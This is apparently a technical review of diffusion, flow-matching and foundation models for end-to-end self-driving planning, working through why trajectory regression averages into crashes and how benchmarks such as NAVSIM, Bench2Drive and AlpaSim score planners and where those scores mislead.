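# Diffusion models and foundation models for joint perception, prediction and planning in self-driving vehicles

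## The driving task, diffusion models and foundation models

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle whose computer steers, accelerates and brakes it for some or all of a journey. Existing systems range from driver assistance, which a human must watch all the time, to robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel inside a limited part of a city. In all of them, the computer must perceive the surroundings through sensors (cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses), predict how other road users will move, and plan a trajectory, which consists of the positions, headings and speeds the vehicle should have over the next few seconds. Engineers call each of these positions a waypoint, and use the term "ego vehicle" for the self-driving vehicle itself to distinguish it from other traffic.

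For most of the past two decades, engineers wrote separate software for perception, prediction and planning and ran it in sequence. Many now train a single network to do all three. They have brought two techniques from outside driving into that network: diffusion models, which became known for generating images, and foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad data such as web text and pictures before adapting them to a task.

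### A parked van in a modular system

The ego vehicle is driving at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h) on a narrow two-way street. A delivery van is parked in its lane 25 m ahead, and an oncoming car is 90 m away, travelling at 10 m/s. A pedestrian is waiting to cross at the far end of the van, with only their head and one shoulder visible to the camera.

In a modular system, a separate component does each job and passes its result on in a fixed format. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. A localisation module first finds the ego vehicle's position on a detailed map. Perception then turns the sensor data into a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds, such as a van standing 25 m ahead, an oncoming car 90 m away moving at 10 m/s, and a pedestrian standing 31 m away. Prediction extends each entry a few seconds into the future. After 5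 s the car will be 50 m nearer, and the pedestrian will either still be waiting or be in the road. The planner compares possible manoeuvres against these forecasts. Passing the van would take about 40 m, or 5 s, most of it in the oncoming lane. By then the oncoming car would be 40 m from the ego vehicle's starting point, which is where the ego vehicle would be trying to return to its own lane. The planner therefore outputs a stop behind the van, and a control module converts that plan into braking.

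Suppose perception estimates the oncoming car's speed as 6 m/s. Prediction multiplies the speed error by time, moving the car 30 m in 5 s and placing it at the 60 m mark. The planner finds a gap of 20 m and pulls out. Prediction and planning both worked correctly on the numbers they received. The system recomputes its plan several times a second, so a better estimate may well arrive, but by then the ego vehicle is in the oncoming lane.

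Information about the pedestrian can also be lost between modules. If the detector assigns the half-hidden figure a confidence of 0.4 and the software drops everything below 0.5, the planner receives a list of two objects that omits the pedestrian, despite the evidence in the image. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, regard such interfaces between modules as the main weakness of the modular design. Engineers may tune a detector to a detection score that has little to do with planning, and a predictor may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. Planners that use language models also depend on the output of perception. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey for Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving*, point to failures that began with wrong heading data alone.

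The design lets separate teams build the components at the same time, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) stresses, and lets an engineer test or replace one without changing the others. After the near miss behind the van, an engineer can find the 6 m/s in the log and identify which component to repair.

### End-to-end driving and what it costs

In end-to-end driving, a network trained as a whole turns sensor data into a trajectory. Training compares this trajectory with a good one, usually the one a human driver took, and adjusts all the network's parameters, including those in the layers that process pixels, to reduce the difference. If faint evidence of pedestrians behind vans helps the network predict where human drivers slow down, training pushes the early layers to preserve that evidence, without an engineer having to choose a detection threshold such as 0.5.

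The other attraction is scale, because a network can learn from more driving data instead of relying on hand-written rules. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe engineers spending years writing rules for the endless supply of rare situations that researchers call the long tail. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the commercial turning point to 2024, when Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software and replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with one network.

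End-to-end systems are harder to inspect. They compute a trajectory from an image through large arrays of numbers with no fixed meaning, so the log has no entry such as "6 m/s". *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, by Jiang, Huang and colleagues, lists this opacity among the persistent problems of end-to-end systems because it complicates safety audits.

Most current designs reduce the problem by still producing intermediate outputs such as object boxes and map elements. Guan and colleagues maintain that such a system counts as end-to-end, provided that training couples these outputs to the final plan. However, a readable intermediate output is weaker evidence than it looks. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) plotted which parts of the scene their planner drew on most. In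 one simulated drive, the planner gave heavy weight to a traffic light, but the car still ran the red light.

### Why averaging fails

Training needs a measure of error, and the simplest choice causes trouble. Replace the van with a crate 1 m wide, lying in the middle of a wide one-way street. The ego vehicle is 1.9 m wide. Human drivers swerve 2 m to the left or 2 m to the right, which leaves about half a metre of clearance, and in the recordings they do each half of the time. Call the sideways offset that the network outputs $y$, with left positive. If training minimises the squared error, the expected error is

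$$\tfrac12 (y-2)^2 + \tfrac12 (y+2)^2 = y^2 + 4 .$$

A correct swerve, $y = 2$ or $y = -2$, has an average squared error of 8. Driving straight into the crate, $y = 0$, has an error of 4, the lowest possible. Training on more data of the same kind makes the network more likely to drive into the crate.

If 70% of drivers go left, the output that minimizes squared error is $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.8$ m, and the car still hits the crate. With absolute error, the other common choice, the best output for the same split is the majority's swerve, which avoids the crate. But with an even split, every output between −2 m and 2 m has the same error, so training does not favor outputs that avoid the crate.

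The mean of a set of outcomes is the single answer with the smallest squared error. Driving situations often have several distinct good outcomes, such as passing or waiting, or going before or after another car. Researchers call these situations multi-mode, and a planner trained to minimize squared error can average the good outcomes into a bad one. *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment* (Zhao, Ban and colleagues, 2025) attributes this problem to all planners that regress a trajectory directly, and *RAPiD* (2026) adds that the path between two valid ones may be physically implausible as well as unsafe.

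The solution is to train a network to represent the full distribution of good trajectories and sample one. A planner can score a fixed set of typical trajectories and pick one, but it is then limited to that set. It can also build a trajectory from discrete actions one at a time, as a language model builds a sentence. Diffusion and flow matching start from random noise and gradually turn it into a trajectory.

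### Diffusion

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise step by step, so that it turns random noise into a sample, here a trajectory. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the method its standard form. Start with a clean example $x_0$ from the data. Mix it with random noise $\epsilon$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, in a proportion that depends on the step $t$:

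$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon .$$

Each step $t$ has a small noise variance $\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the factors $\alpha_s = 1-\beta_s$ up to that step. It falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and increased $\beta_t$ from 0.0001 to 0.02, which brings $\bar\alpha_t$ down to about 0.00004. By the last step, a 2 m swerve has shrunk to little more than 1 cm, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 1 m.

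Training picks an example, a step and a noise sample at random, gives the network the mixture, and asks for the noise. The loss is the squared error of that guess:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's output. To generate something new, the computer starts from pure noise and works backwards from the last step to the first. Each denoising step subtracts a portion of the predicted noise, rescales, and adds a little fresh noise $z$ of size $\sigma_t$, except at the very end:

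$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big) + \sigma_t z .$$

Knowing the noise is equivalent to knowing the clean answer, so the network is in effect guessing the final swerve from a noisy one. Squared error works here, although it caused the problem earlier, because the network now averages only over swerves that could have produced its noisy input. For the crate, with an even split, the best guess is $2\tanh\big(2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)$. If the noisy value is 0.3 m to the left, the best guess is 0.12 m when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01 (almost all noise), which is close to the useless average. It rises to 1.38 m when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5 and 2.00 m when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9. A slight lean in the random start, or in the noise of the early steps, therefore grows into a full swerve to that side.

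In a planner, $x_0$ is a whole trajectory and the network also receives a description of the scene. *Unleashing the Potential of Diffusion Models for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Tan et al., 2026) represents each waypoint by its two coordinates and the cosine and sine of its heading. The network denoises all waypoints together, conditioned on the detected objects, the lanes and the navigation route. Running it again with different noise gives a different trajectory, so a planner can collect several candidates for one scene.

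### Flow matching

Flow matching is a close relative in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise to data. Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, treat diffusion as one member of the same family, with a particular choice of route between the two. The notation runs the other way round: $x_0$ is now the noise and $x_1$ the clean example. The most common version joins them by a straight line,

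$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0 , \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 ,$$

and along a straight line the velocity is constant, $x_1 - x_0$. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's output $v_\theta(x_t,t)$ and that target. Generation starts from noise at $t=0$ and follows the learned velocity to $t=1$ in small steps, each of the form $x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$. This velocity describes how the sample changes during generation and has nothing to do with the speed of the car.

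The line is straight for each pair of noise and data, but many lines cross. From a starting value of 0.4 m, half of the training examples pull towards 2 m and half towards −2 m, and the network can only learn the average pull. As *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) explains, the paths at generation time therefore curve. For the crate one can compute the ideal velocity exactly and follow it in four steps:

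| Time $t$ | Sample (m) | Best guess of the final swerve (m) | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.81 | 2.87 |
| 0.75 | 1.09 | 2.00 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 2.00 | | |

The sample drifts towards the middle, turns, and ends in a clean swerve to the left. A start at −0.4 m would end at −2 m. The random start decides the side, and *MARS Policy* (2026) gives the same explanation for why a model whose own loss averages can still produce varied answers. With a single step from 0 to 1, the sample lands at $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$, in the crate. Every step requires a pass through the network, and a car has little time, so much of the work on driving planners aims to use few steps. DiffusionDrive, for example, starts from typical trajectories with a little noise added.

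Holtz and colleagues compared regression and diffusion planners on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes on which the model does the driving. When the output was a trajectory, the regression planner completed 51.7% of routes successfully and the diffusion planner 56.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points for the latter. They then split the output into a path, with points at fixed distances, and a target speed, which removes most of the ambiguity between waiting and going from the path. With this output, the regression planner scored 57.4% and the diffusion planner 59.4%. Changing the output therefore improved the regression planner's score more than switching to diffusion did. Diffusion's advantage grew with more training data. Regression was slightly ahead on small training sets, but its gains slowed beyond about 8,000 scenes, while those of diffusion did not.

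In robotics too, *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) questions whether generative controllers learn several distinct answers on popular benchmarks, including some that researchers chose to demonstrate that ability. The crate example shows that averaging can be fatal, but not how often it causes a given planner's failures.

### Transformers, pretraining and models that take in language

Most of these networks are transformers. A transformer works on a set of vectors, often called tokens, that each represent a piece of the input, such as a word, a patch of an image or a stretch of lane. An attention layer compares each token with the others, uses the comparison to weight them, and updates the token with a weighted sum of their contents. A token for the ego vehicle's plan can therefore take up information from a pedestrian's token, wherever the pedestrian appears in the image. Driving networks also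 use queries, which are learned vectors that each collect information about one object, map element or plan. In *UniTeD* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), queries for road users, the map and the plan all attend to one another in the same layer, so a change in the plan can also revise the estimate of an object.

Pretraining means training a network on a broad task with plentiful data before training it on the task of interest. A language model learns to predict the next word of web text and picks up a good deal about the world in the process. Developers then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller, specialised dataset. A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Developers hope that broad pretraining will help vehicles handle rare situations, known as the long tail. A fleet may record few ambulances in unusual places,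 but a model trained on text about sirens has some basis for giving way.

A vision-language model (VLM) is a foundation model that takes images and text and produces text. Given the street with the van, it might write that a pedestrian is half hidden and may step out. Jiang and colleagues call VLMs in driving passive because they describe a scene and leave the driving to other software. The descriptions can also be wrong. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a VLM to produce driving actions, such as a trajectory that slows to walking pace beside the van. It can write the actions as tokens, like words, or, like NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, pass its internal state to an attached network that generates the trajectory by diffusion or flow matching.

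VLAs may also restore some of the lost inspectability. According to *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), end-to-end networks without language offer no principled way to examine their reasoning or steer them with explicit commands. A VLA can output a reason for its action, but that reason may not be what produced the action, and Jiang and colleagues note that such explanations carry no formal safety guarantee.

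### Learning from drivers and learning from outcomes

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce recorded human driving. The data are easy to collect because every human journey supplies them, and the resulting driving style feels natural to passengers. Its weakness is that small errors make the car drift. A heading error of one degree carries the car almost 0.9 m sideways over 50 m. Good drivers rarely drift like this, so the recordings hold few examples of how to recover, and the model's next output is likely to be worse. Guan and colleagues describe how such errors compound until the car leaves its route or collides.

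Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding good outcomes of its own actions. The model tries a manoeuvre, usually in simulation, and training makes that manoeuvre more likely if it led to safe progress and less likely if it led to a collision. Simulation can produce any number of rare and dangerous events, and the model can learn to drive better than the people in the recordings. But developers have to define the reward, and the model can learn only the traffic behaviour that its simulator reproduces.

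Developers commonly use imitation first, to get a competent baseline, and then RL, to improve safety in rare cases. Zheng and colleagues trained their diffusion planner this way and drove it for 200 km on real roads, where it performed ten times better than their starting model. The improvement comes from their changes to the loss, the trajectory format and the amount of data as well as from the RL.

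### Dates

ALVINN, a small network that steered from road images, dates from the late 1980s, but modular systems dominated after Stanford's car Stanley won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a US military-funded desert race. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) counts the race as a pivotal early moment. In 2016 NVIDIA showed that a deeper network could steer on real roads from camera images alone. Diffusion took its present form in 2020, and flow matching appeared in 2022. In 2023 UniAD combined perception, prediction and planning in one network organised around the final plan, and MotionDiffuser used diffusion to generate joint trajectories for several road users. Diffusion Planner then used diffusion to drive the ego vehicle in simulation, though *MOJITO* (2026) notes that most such planners still work from a ready-made map and object list rather than sensor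 data. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) multiplied in 2025. By June 2026, UniTeD (Zhao and colleagues) denoised objects, map and plan together from camera images in a single process.

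## Choosing the tests before building the model

Zhao and colleagues report three main scores for UniTeD, each out of 100: 87.25 on Bench2Drive, a PDMS of 90.24 and an EPDMS of 90.13. The Bench2Drive score comes from driving a simulated car along whole routes, while the PDMS and EPDMS come from grading four-second plans against recorded scenes. A planner can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, and developers tend to improve whichever score they watch, so a team should choose its tests before its architecture.

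An open-loop test grades a plan without carrying it out. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, and its errors affect the camera images it receives next. Many current benchmarks fall between the two.

### Distance to a recording

Papers on early end-to-end planners mostly compared them on nuScenes, a public dataset built for perception tasks such as object detection. The planner receives a recorded scene, and its score is the L2 error, the average distance between its waypoints and the human driver's. L2 error has the same flaw as squared error in training. If the recorded driver passed 2 m to the right of a crate, a good plan that passes 2 m to the left is 4 m off at that point, while a plan that drives straight into the crate is only 2 m off.

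Planners can also do well in open-loop tests without cameras. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on the car's past trajectory, velocity and similar readings, with no images or lidar. Its average L2 error was about 20% lower than that of planners that relied on perception. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that camera-based planners made little use of their images once they also received the car's ego status (its speed, acceleration and yaw angle).

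*NAVSIM* (2024) gives two reasons. About three quarters of nuScenes scenes are straight driving, where continuing as before is nearly always right. Many planners also received a left, straight or right command that their developers had derived from the end of the human trajectory, so the input contained part of the answer.

Copying the current speed remains a problem beyond the benchmark. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which describes an open camera-based policy, treats it as one of two main training problems because a car that does this brakes too late when the vehicle ahead slows down.

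### NAVSIM and a score by hand

NAVSIM replaced the distance metric with a short simulation. From 120 hours of real driving, it removed frames in which a car holding its speed and heading already scored above 80, and frames in which the human scored below 80. This filtering lowered the constant-speed car's score from 79 to 22 and raised the human's from 91 to 95. On the resulting test set of 12,000 frames, called navtest, a network given only the ego status reaches 65.6, the camera planners of 2024 reached about 84, and the recorded human scores 94.8.

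The model receives its sensor data once and commits to a four-second trajectory. A controller then follows that trajectory in a top-down drawing of the scene, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. The resulting PDM score (PDMS) is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12} .$$

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 after hitting a road user, 0.5 after hitting a static object and otherwise 1.
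- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and otherwise 1.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, divided by the distance that a rule-based planner with perfect information could cover safely, with a maximum of 1.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if at any moment the car, continuing at its current speed and heading, would hit something within a set time.
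- C (comfort) checks acceleration and jerk against fixed limits.

Suppose the crate in the street is now 25 m ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 8 m/s, and the rule-based planner gets round it at a steady speed, covering 32 m in 4 s. The safe, slow plan brakes at 2 m/s² and stops after 16 m, half that distance, so its EP is 0.5. At its current speed it is always at least 3 s from the crate, so it passes the TTC check. The fast plan goes round the crate at 8 m/s but puts two wheels over the kerb.

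| Plan | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | PDMS (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop 9 m before the crate | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 79.2 |
| Swing wide, two wheels over the kerb | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carry straight on and hit the crate | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 29.2 |

The fast plan loses marks only because of the kerb. In the third row, hitting the crate loses fewer points than touching the pavement, which is an odd result of the weights. The first row matters more in practice, because a car that stops and never gets past the crate still scores 79. The simulation ends after four seconds, so the car loses no more points for staying stuck.

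*S2Planner* (2026) warns against rebuilding a dataset's PDMS from a published table of subscores, because applying the formula to averaged subscores can give a different result from averaging the scores themselves. For example, the mean score of the first two rows is 39.6, but putting their averaged columns into the formula (DAC 0.5, EP 0.75) gives 44.8.

### What EPDMS and pseudo-simulation add

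PDMS ignores red lights and wrong-way driving. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced NAVSIM's second version, whose extended score (EPDMS) adds a multiplier for each of these and changes the average to

$$\frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16} .$$

HC is the earlier comfort check renamed. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes the two additions. Lane keeping (LK) fails a car that stays too far from the lane centre for too long, except at intersections. Extended comfort (EC) fails a planner whose successive plans differ sharply in acceleration or jerk. A filter also cancels any penalty that the human driver incurred in the same scene, so a planner can cross the centre line to pass an obstacle without penalty if the human driver did too. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide real failures,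 because human drivers make mistakes. If the stopped car passes all the new checks, its score rises to 13.5/16, or 84.4.

The larger change is a second stage. Before any planner takes the test, the developers reconstruct each scene in 3D from the recording and render camera images from positions around the point that the human driver reached after 4 s. These positions lie up to 2 m to either side and 5 m apart along the road. The planner first plans from the real images, and this time simulated vehicles react to it. It then plans again from each rendered position, about 12 per scene. Positions close to where its first plan ended count most, with a weight of

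$$w^i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i-\hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = 0.1,$$

where $x^i$ is the rendered position and $\hat x$ the end of the first plan. With distances in metres, a position 0.5 m away has a weight of 0.29, and one 1 m away has 0.007. The final score is the first-stage score times the weighted average of the second.

This tests whether a planner can recover from a position that the human driver never occupied. Latent TransFuser, a camera-based planner trained only on real images, scored 62.3 on real first-stage images and 61.0 on rendered versions of them, so rendering had little effect on its score. It scored 44.2 from the shifted positions.

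Many papers nevertheless report an EPDMS on navtest, which Cao and colleagues discourage because it leaves out the second stage. DrivoR, the planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026), has an EPDMS of 90.1 on navtest and 54.5 on navhard, the official two-stage set of difficult scenes, so an EPDMS means little without the name of its test set.

### Letting the model drive

Bench2Drive runs in CARLA, a simulator built on a game engine, and its routes cover 44 kinds of interactive situation. Other road users react to the ego vehicle. The Driving Score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route after hitting a vehicle and running a red light gets 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. A car that stops permanently behind a crate a quarter of the way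 along gets at most 25, compared with 79 on NAVSIM.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, point out that Bench2Drive has two protocols. One multiplies penalties for slow driving into the score, and the other reports speed separately. As a result, the planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the first and 73.86 under the second. CARLA's other drawback is that its images don't look much like real streets.

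nuPlan avoids the problem by using no images. It gives a planner the true positions of all road users and a detailed map, then simulates 15 s of driving in which the other vehicles either replay a recording or follow a simple distance-keeping rule. This tests planning alone, and a planner that needs cameras cannot take part.

HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey rebuild real recordings in 3D and render new camera images from wherever the model drives. The images are faithful only near the recorded path, so AlpaSim restricts the drive to a corridor of 4 m on either side, according to *Argus* (2026). Scenes last about 20 s on one track of AlpaSim's 2026 challenge and 5.5 s on the other. A drive scores zero if the model has an at-fault collision or leaves the road or the corridor. Otherwise the score rises with progress and reaches its maximum at 80% of the recorded distance. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026)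 replaces AlpaSim's 3D reconstruction with generated video.

A simulator with realistic images can still have unrealistic traffic. In the AlpaSim challenge, the other vehicles replay their recorded motion. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that if the ego vehicle stops correctly but sets off later than the human driver did, the replayed car behind runs into it. The scorer also ignores traffic lights.

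According to *PlanWAM* (2026), HUGSIM's 436 scenarios range from an easy level with no added vehicles to an extreme one where added vehicles steer to intercept the ego vehicle. *HUGSIM* (2024) defines its HD-Score as the fraction of the route completed, multiplied by the average over time of a PDMS-like score that omits ego progress. A replay of the human drive scores 0.88 without the added vehicles but 0.15 with them, because it cannot react to other vehicles, so it is not an upper limit on a planner's score. Papers also don't all use the same scenarios, and *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) uses only 345 of them.

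A total score can also hide a basic weakness. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extracted 269 turns from the three simulators. Four released models with an EPDMS of about 90 produced successful plans for 86–95% of the turns in NAVSIM. When the same models drove the car, they passed only 9–68% of the turns, even though the rule for passing was looser. Replays of human driving passed 88–100%. In nine out of ten failures, the car hit no other vehicle. Most often it left the road or hit something at the roadside.

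Rotating a car by 4° as it entered the junction made it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed, while moving it sideways 5 cm had almost no effect. NAVSIM's first version cannot detect this sensitivity to rotation because every test frame lies on a human driver's path.

### Rated plans for rare scenes

Ordinary driving logs contain few emergencies. To build the *WOD-E2E* dataset, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched Waymo's recordings for them. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, automatic rules and a language model kept 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about a third of that. The dataset has 4,021 segments with debris, animals, emergency vehicles, cyclists losing control and similar events.

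Xu and colleagues argue that PDMS is a poor fit for such scenes because it requires a labelled box for every obstacle, which a flock of birds does not have, and gives zero to a car that leaves the road to avoid a crash. Waymo's raters therefore score three possible five-second trajectories per scene from 0 to 10, deducting 2 points for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's plan gets the rating of a trajectory if it is within a permitted distance of that trajectory at 3 s and 5 s. Beyond that distance, the rating falls tenfold for each further multiple of the distance.

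Suppose the car is travelling at 11 m/s and the best trajectory is rated 10. The permitted sideways error at 5 s is 1.8 m. A plan that is close enough at 3 s but 2.7 m off at 5 s scores 10 at 3 s and $10 \times 0.1^{0.5} = 3.2$ at 5 s, for an average of 6.6. No plan scores below 4, so a turn in the wrong direction is penalized less than one might expect, and a sensible plan that falls between the rated ones can get the same 4. This minimum narrows the range of scores, and the detailed 2025 entries scored between 7.54 and 7.99. Across 19 submissions, the ratings were only weakly related to distance from the recorded path. The test is still open-loop, so it does not measure what happens when the car follows a plan.

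### How well one score predicts another

*NAVSIM* compared open-loop scores with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 151 planners and found that PDMS correlated with it better than distance to the recorded trajectory did. Cao and colleagues made a similar comparison with 83 planners and a reduced EPDMS. The score's correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.83 with one stage of testing and 0.89 with two, and the two-stage test needed a sixth as many planner runs as closed-loop simulation. Distance error had almost no correlation with closed-loop driving. The planners in both studies were given true object positions, so these results don't account for errors in detecting objects from camera images.

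Wang and colleagues collected published results for camera-based planners. The rank correlation between L2 error and Bench2Drive's Driving Score was −0.36 over seven planners, too weak to distinguish from chance. For PDMS, it was 0.90 over eight planners. Of the PDMS subscores, ego progress correlated most strongly with Driving Score (0.83) and collision avoidance least (0.45). SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight and a higher PDMS than VADv2 (91.6 against 89.3), but a lower Driving Score (66.8 against 76.2). Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises.

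The 0.90 owes a lot to weak planners. The sample runs from a PDMS of 83.4 to 93.5, and among the top four by PDMS the rank correlation is 0.6, on far too few points to trust. *Lao Siji* allows a stricter comparison, because Gao and colleagues ran each model with fixed weights on every benchmark (AlpaSim and HUGSIM scores ×100):

| Model | NAVSIM PDMS | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
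| DrivoR, which scores candidate trajectories | 93.7 | 34.9 | 32.2 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA, built on a world model | 91.7 | 33.1 | 46.1 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA, a vision-language-action model | 89.5 | 18.5 | 28.0 | 13.6 |
| py123d_garage, KE:SAI's camera policy | 88.6 | 77.4 | 45.7 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji, an adapted driver-assistance model | 88.5 | 90.7 | 46.0 | 49.4 |

The two models with the lowest PDMS have the highest scores on AlpaSim and Odyssey. Both had trained on scenes from AlpaSim's dataset, which explains much of their lead there, and Odyssey shares some recordings with Lao Siji's training data. In *LaWanle*, models passed 64% of turns on the simulator their developers had used for training or reported results on, and 36% on the others. A closed-loop score is therefore more informative if the simulator is new to the model.

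All of these scores are linked even more weakly to performance on real roads. Cao and colleagues don't claim such a link for pseudo-simulation, and Zheng and colleagues found a gap between their diffusion planner's open-loop and road scores.

### Scores in late 2026 and the one-point gap

PDMS no longer separates the leading planners on navtest. Four versions of the planner in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* score between 94.8 and 95.6, level with or above the recorded human. Bench2Drive is close to having the same problem, with 89.15 for *SparseDriveV2* (2026) and 87.25 for UniTeD, though it still separates these from older planners, which score in the 40s and 50s. navhard leaves more room for improvement. In March 2026, DrivoR led the camera-based entries with 54.5, and a rule-based planner with perfect information reached only 56.6. Planners' scores differ most in AlpaSim and the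 turn tests.

Two papers that each train a planner once could report PDMS scores of 90.2 and 91.2 even if the planners are equally good. A deterministic planner gets the same NAVSIM score every time it is tested, so this noise comes from training. *NAVSIM* trained one planner three times and got 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4, a standard deviation of 0.56. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.56 × √2 = 0.79, so two equally good planners would differ by a point or more about one time in five. Averaging three runs of each planner reduces that to about 3%. A diffusion planner's score also varies between tests unless its developers fix the random noise it starts from.

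A one-point difference is weaker evidence in closed-loop tests. Wang and colleagues put the run-to-run variation on Bench2Drive at about 5 points. On the AlpaSim scenes in *Lao Siji*, a difference is meaningful only above 2.0 points with three training seeds or 3.4 with one, and a single HUGSIM result is uncertain by about 3 points. The 0.4 points between the three best HUGSIM scores in the table and a one-point lead on Bench2Drive are therefore too small to show which model is better.

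*S2Planner* notes that NAVSIM has no standard validation set. A team that picks its best checkpoint on navtest partly fits its model to the test, which biases the score in a way that error bars do not show. The team should instead pick the checkpoint using whole driving logs held back from the training data.

### A recommended set

Guan and colleagues advise combining at least one test on real recordings with one closed-loop test in which traffic reacts. Because of the failures above, a wider set of tests is needed, with the same model weights in every test and at least three training runs where resources allow. The first two tests take little enough compute to run in every experiment, and the others suit models that have passed them. nuPlan is suitable only for planners that take object positions as input.

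| Test | Failure that it catches |
|---|---|
| navtest, against a copy of the planner trained without cameras | The planner extrapolates its own motion and makes little use of its images |
| PDMS on navtest, with every subscore | Plans collide or leave the road in everyday scenes |
| Two-stage EPDMS on navhard | The planner cannot recover from a small drift, or runs red lights |
| Bench2Drive, several runs under a named protocol | The car hesitates, blocks the road or misjudges traffic that reacts to it |
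| AlpaSim, HUGSIM or Odyssey, whichever is new to the model, with a pass rate for each manoeuvre | Small errors grow during driving, above all in turns |
| WOD-E2E | The planner chooses badly around rare obstacles that have no labelled box |

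## Generating a driving trajectory by diffusion

A diffusion planner usually has two parts. A perception network turns camera images, and often lidar points, into features that describe the scene. A smaller network, the decoder, uses those features to turn random noise into a trajectory. Developers choose what scene information the decoder receives, where denoising starts, which quantity the network predicts and how it represents the trajectory. In Zheng and colleagues' road tests, changing how the trajectory was represented raised the score most, although the open-loop score hardly changed.

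### What the decoder reads

Zheng and colleagues built their planner, Hyper Diffusion Planner, from standard parts. Its perception network merges camera and lidar data into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid of features around the car. One set of queries extracts information about vehicles and pedestrians from this grid, and another extracts information about lanes. The network adds tokens for the navigation route, and attention layers pass information among the route tokens and both sets of queries.

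The decoder is a small transformer of six blocks. Its input is the noisy trajectory, with one token per waypoint, and the car's current velocity. In each block, the waypoint tokens attend to one another, which keeps the trajectory coherent, and then to the scene tokens, so that lanes and pedestrians can influence the waypoints. Every block also receives the noise level, because the decoder should rely more on an almost clean trajectory than on an almost random one.

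In *DiffusionDrive*, Liao, Chen and colleagues also give the decoder direct access to the BEV grid, where it looks up the features at the places a candidate trajectory passes through. The decoder's PDMS was 55.1 when it read only one summary vector of the scene, and 87.1 with the lookup. Adding attention to the detected road users and a second decoder layer raised it to 88.1. A planner with an older and much larger type of decoder scored 85.7 from the summary vector alone, so the vector held most of the information, but the compact decoder could not extract it.

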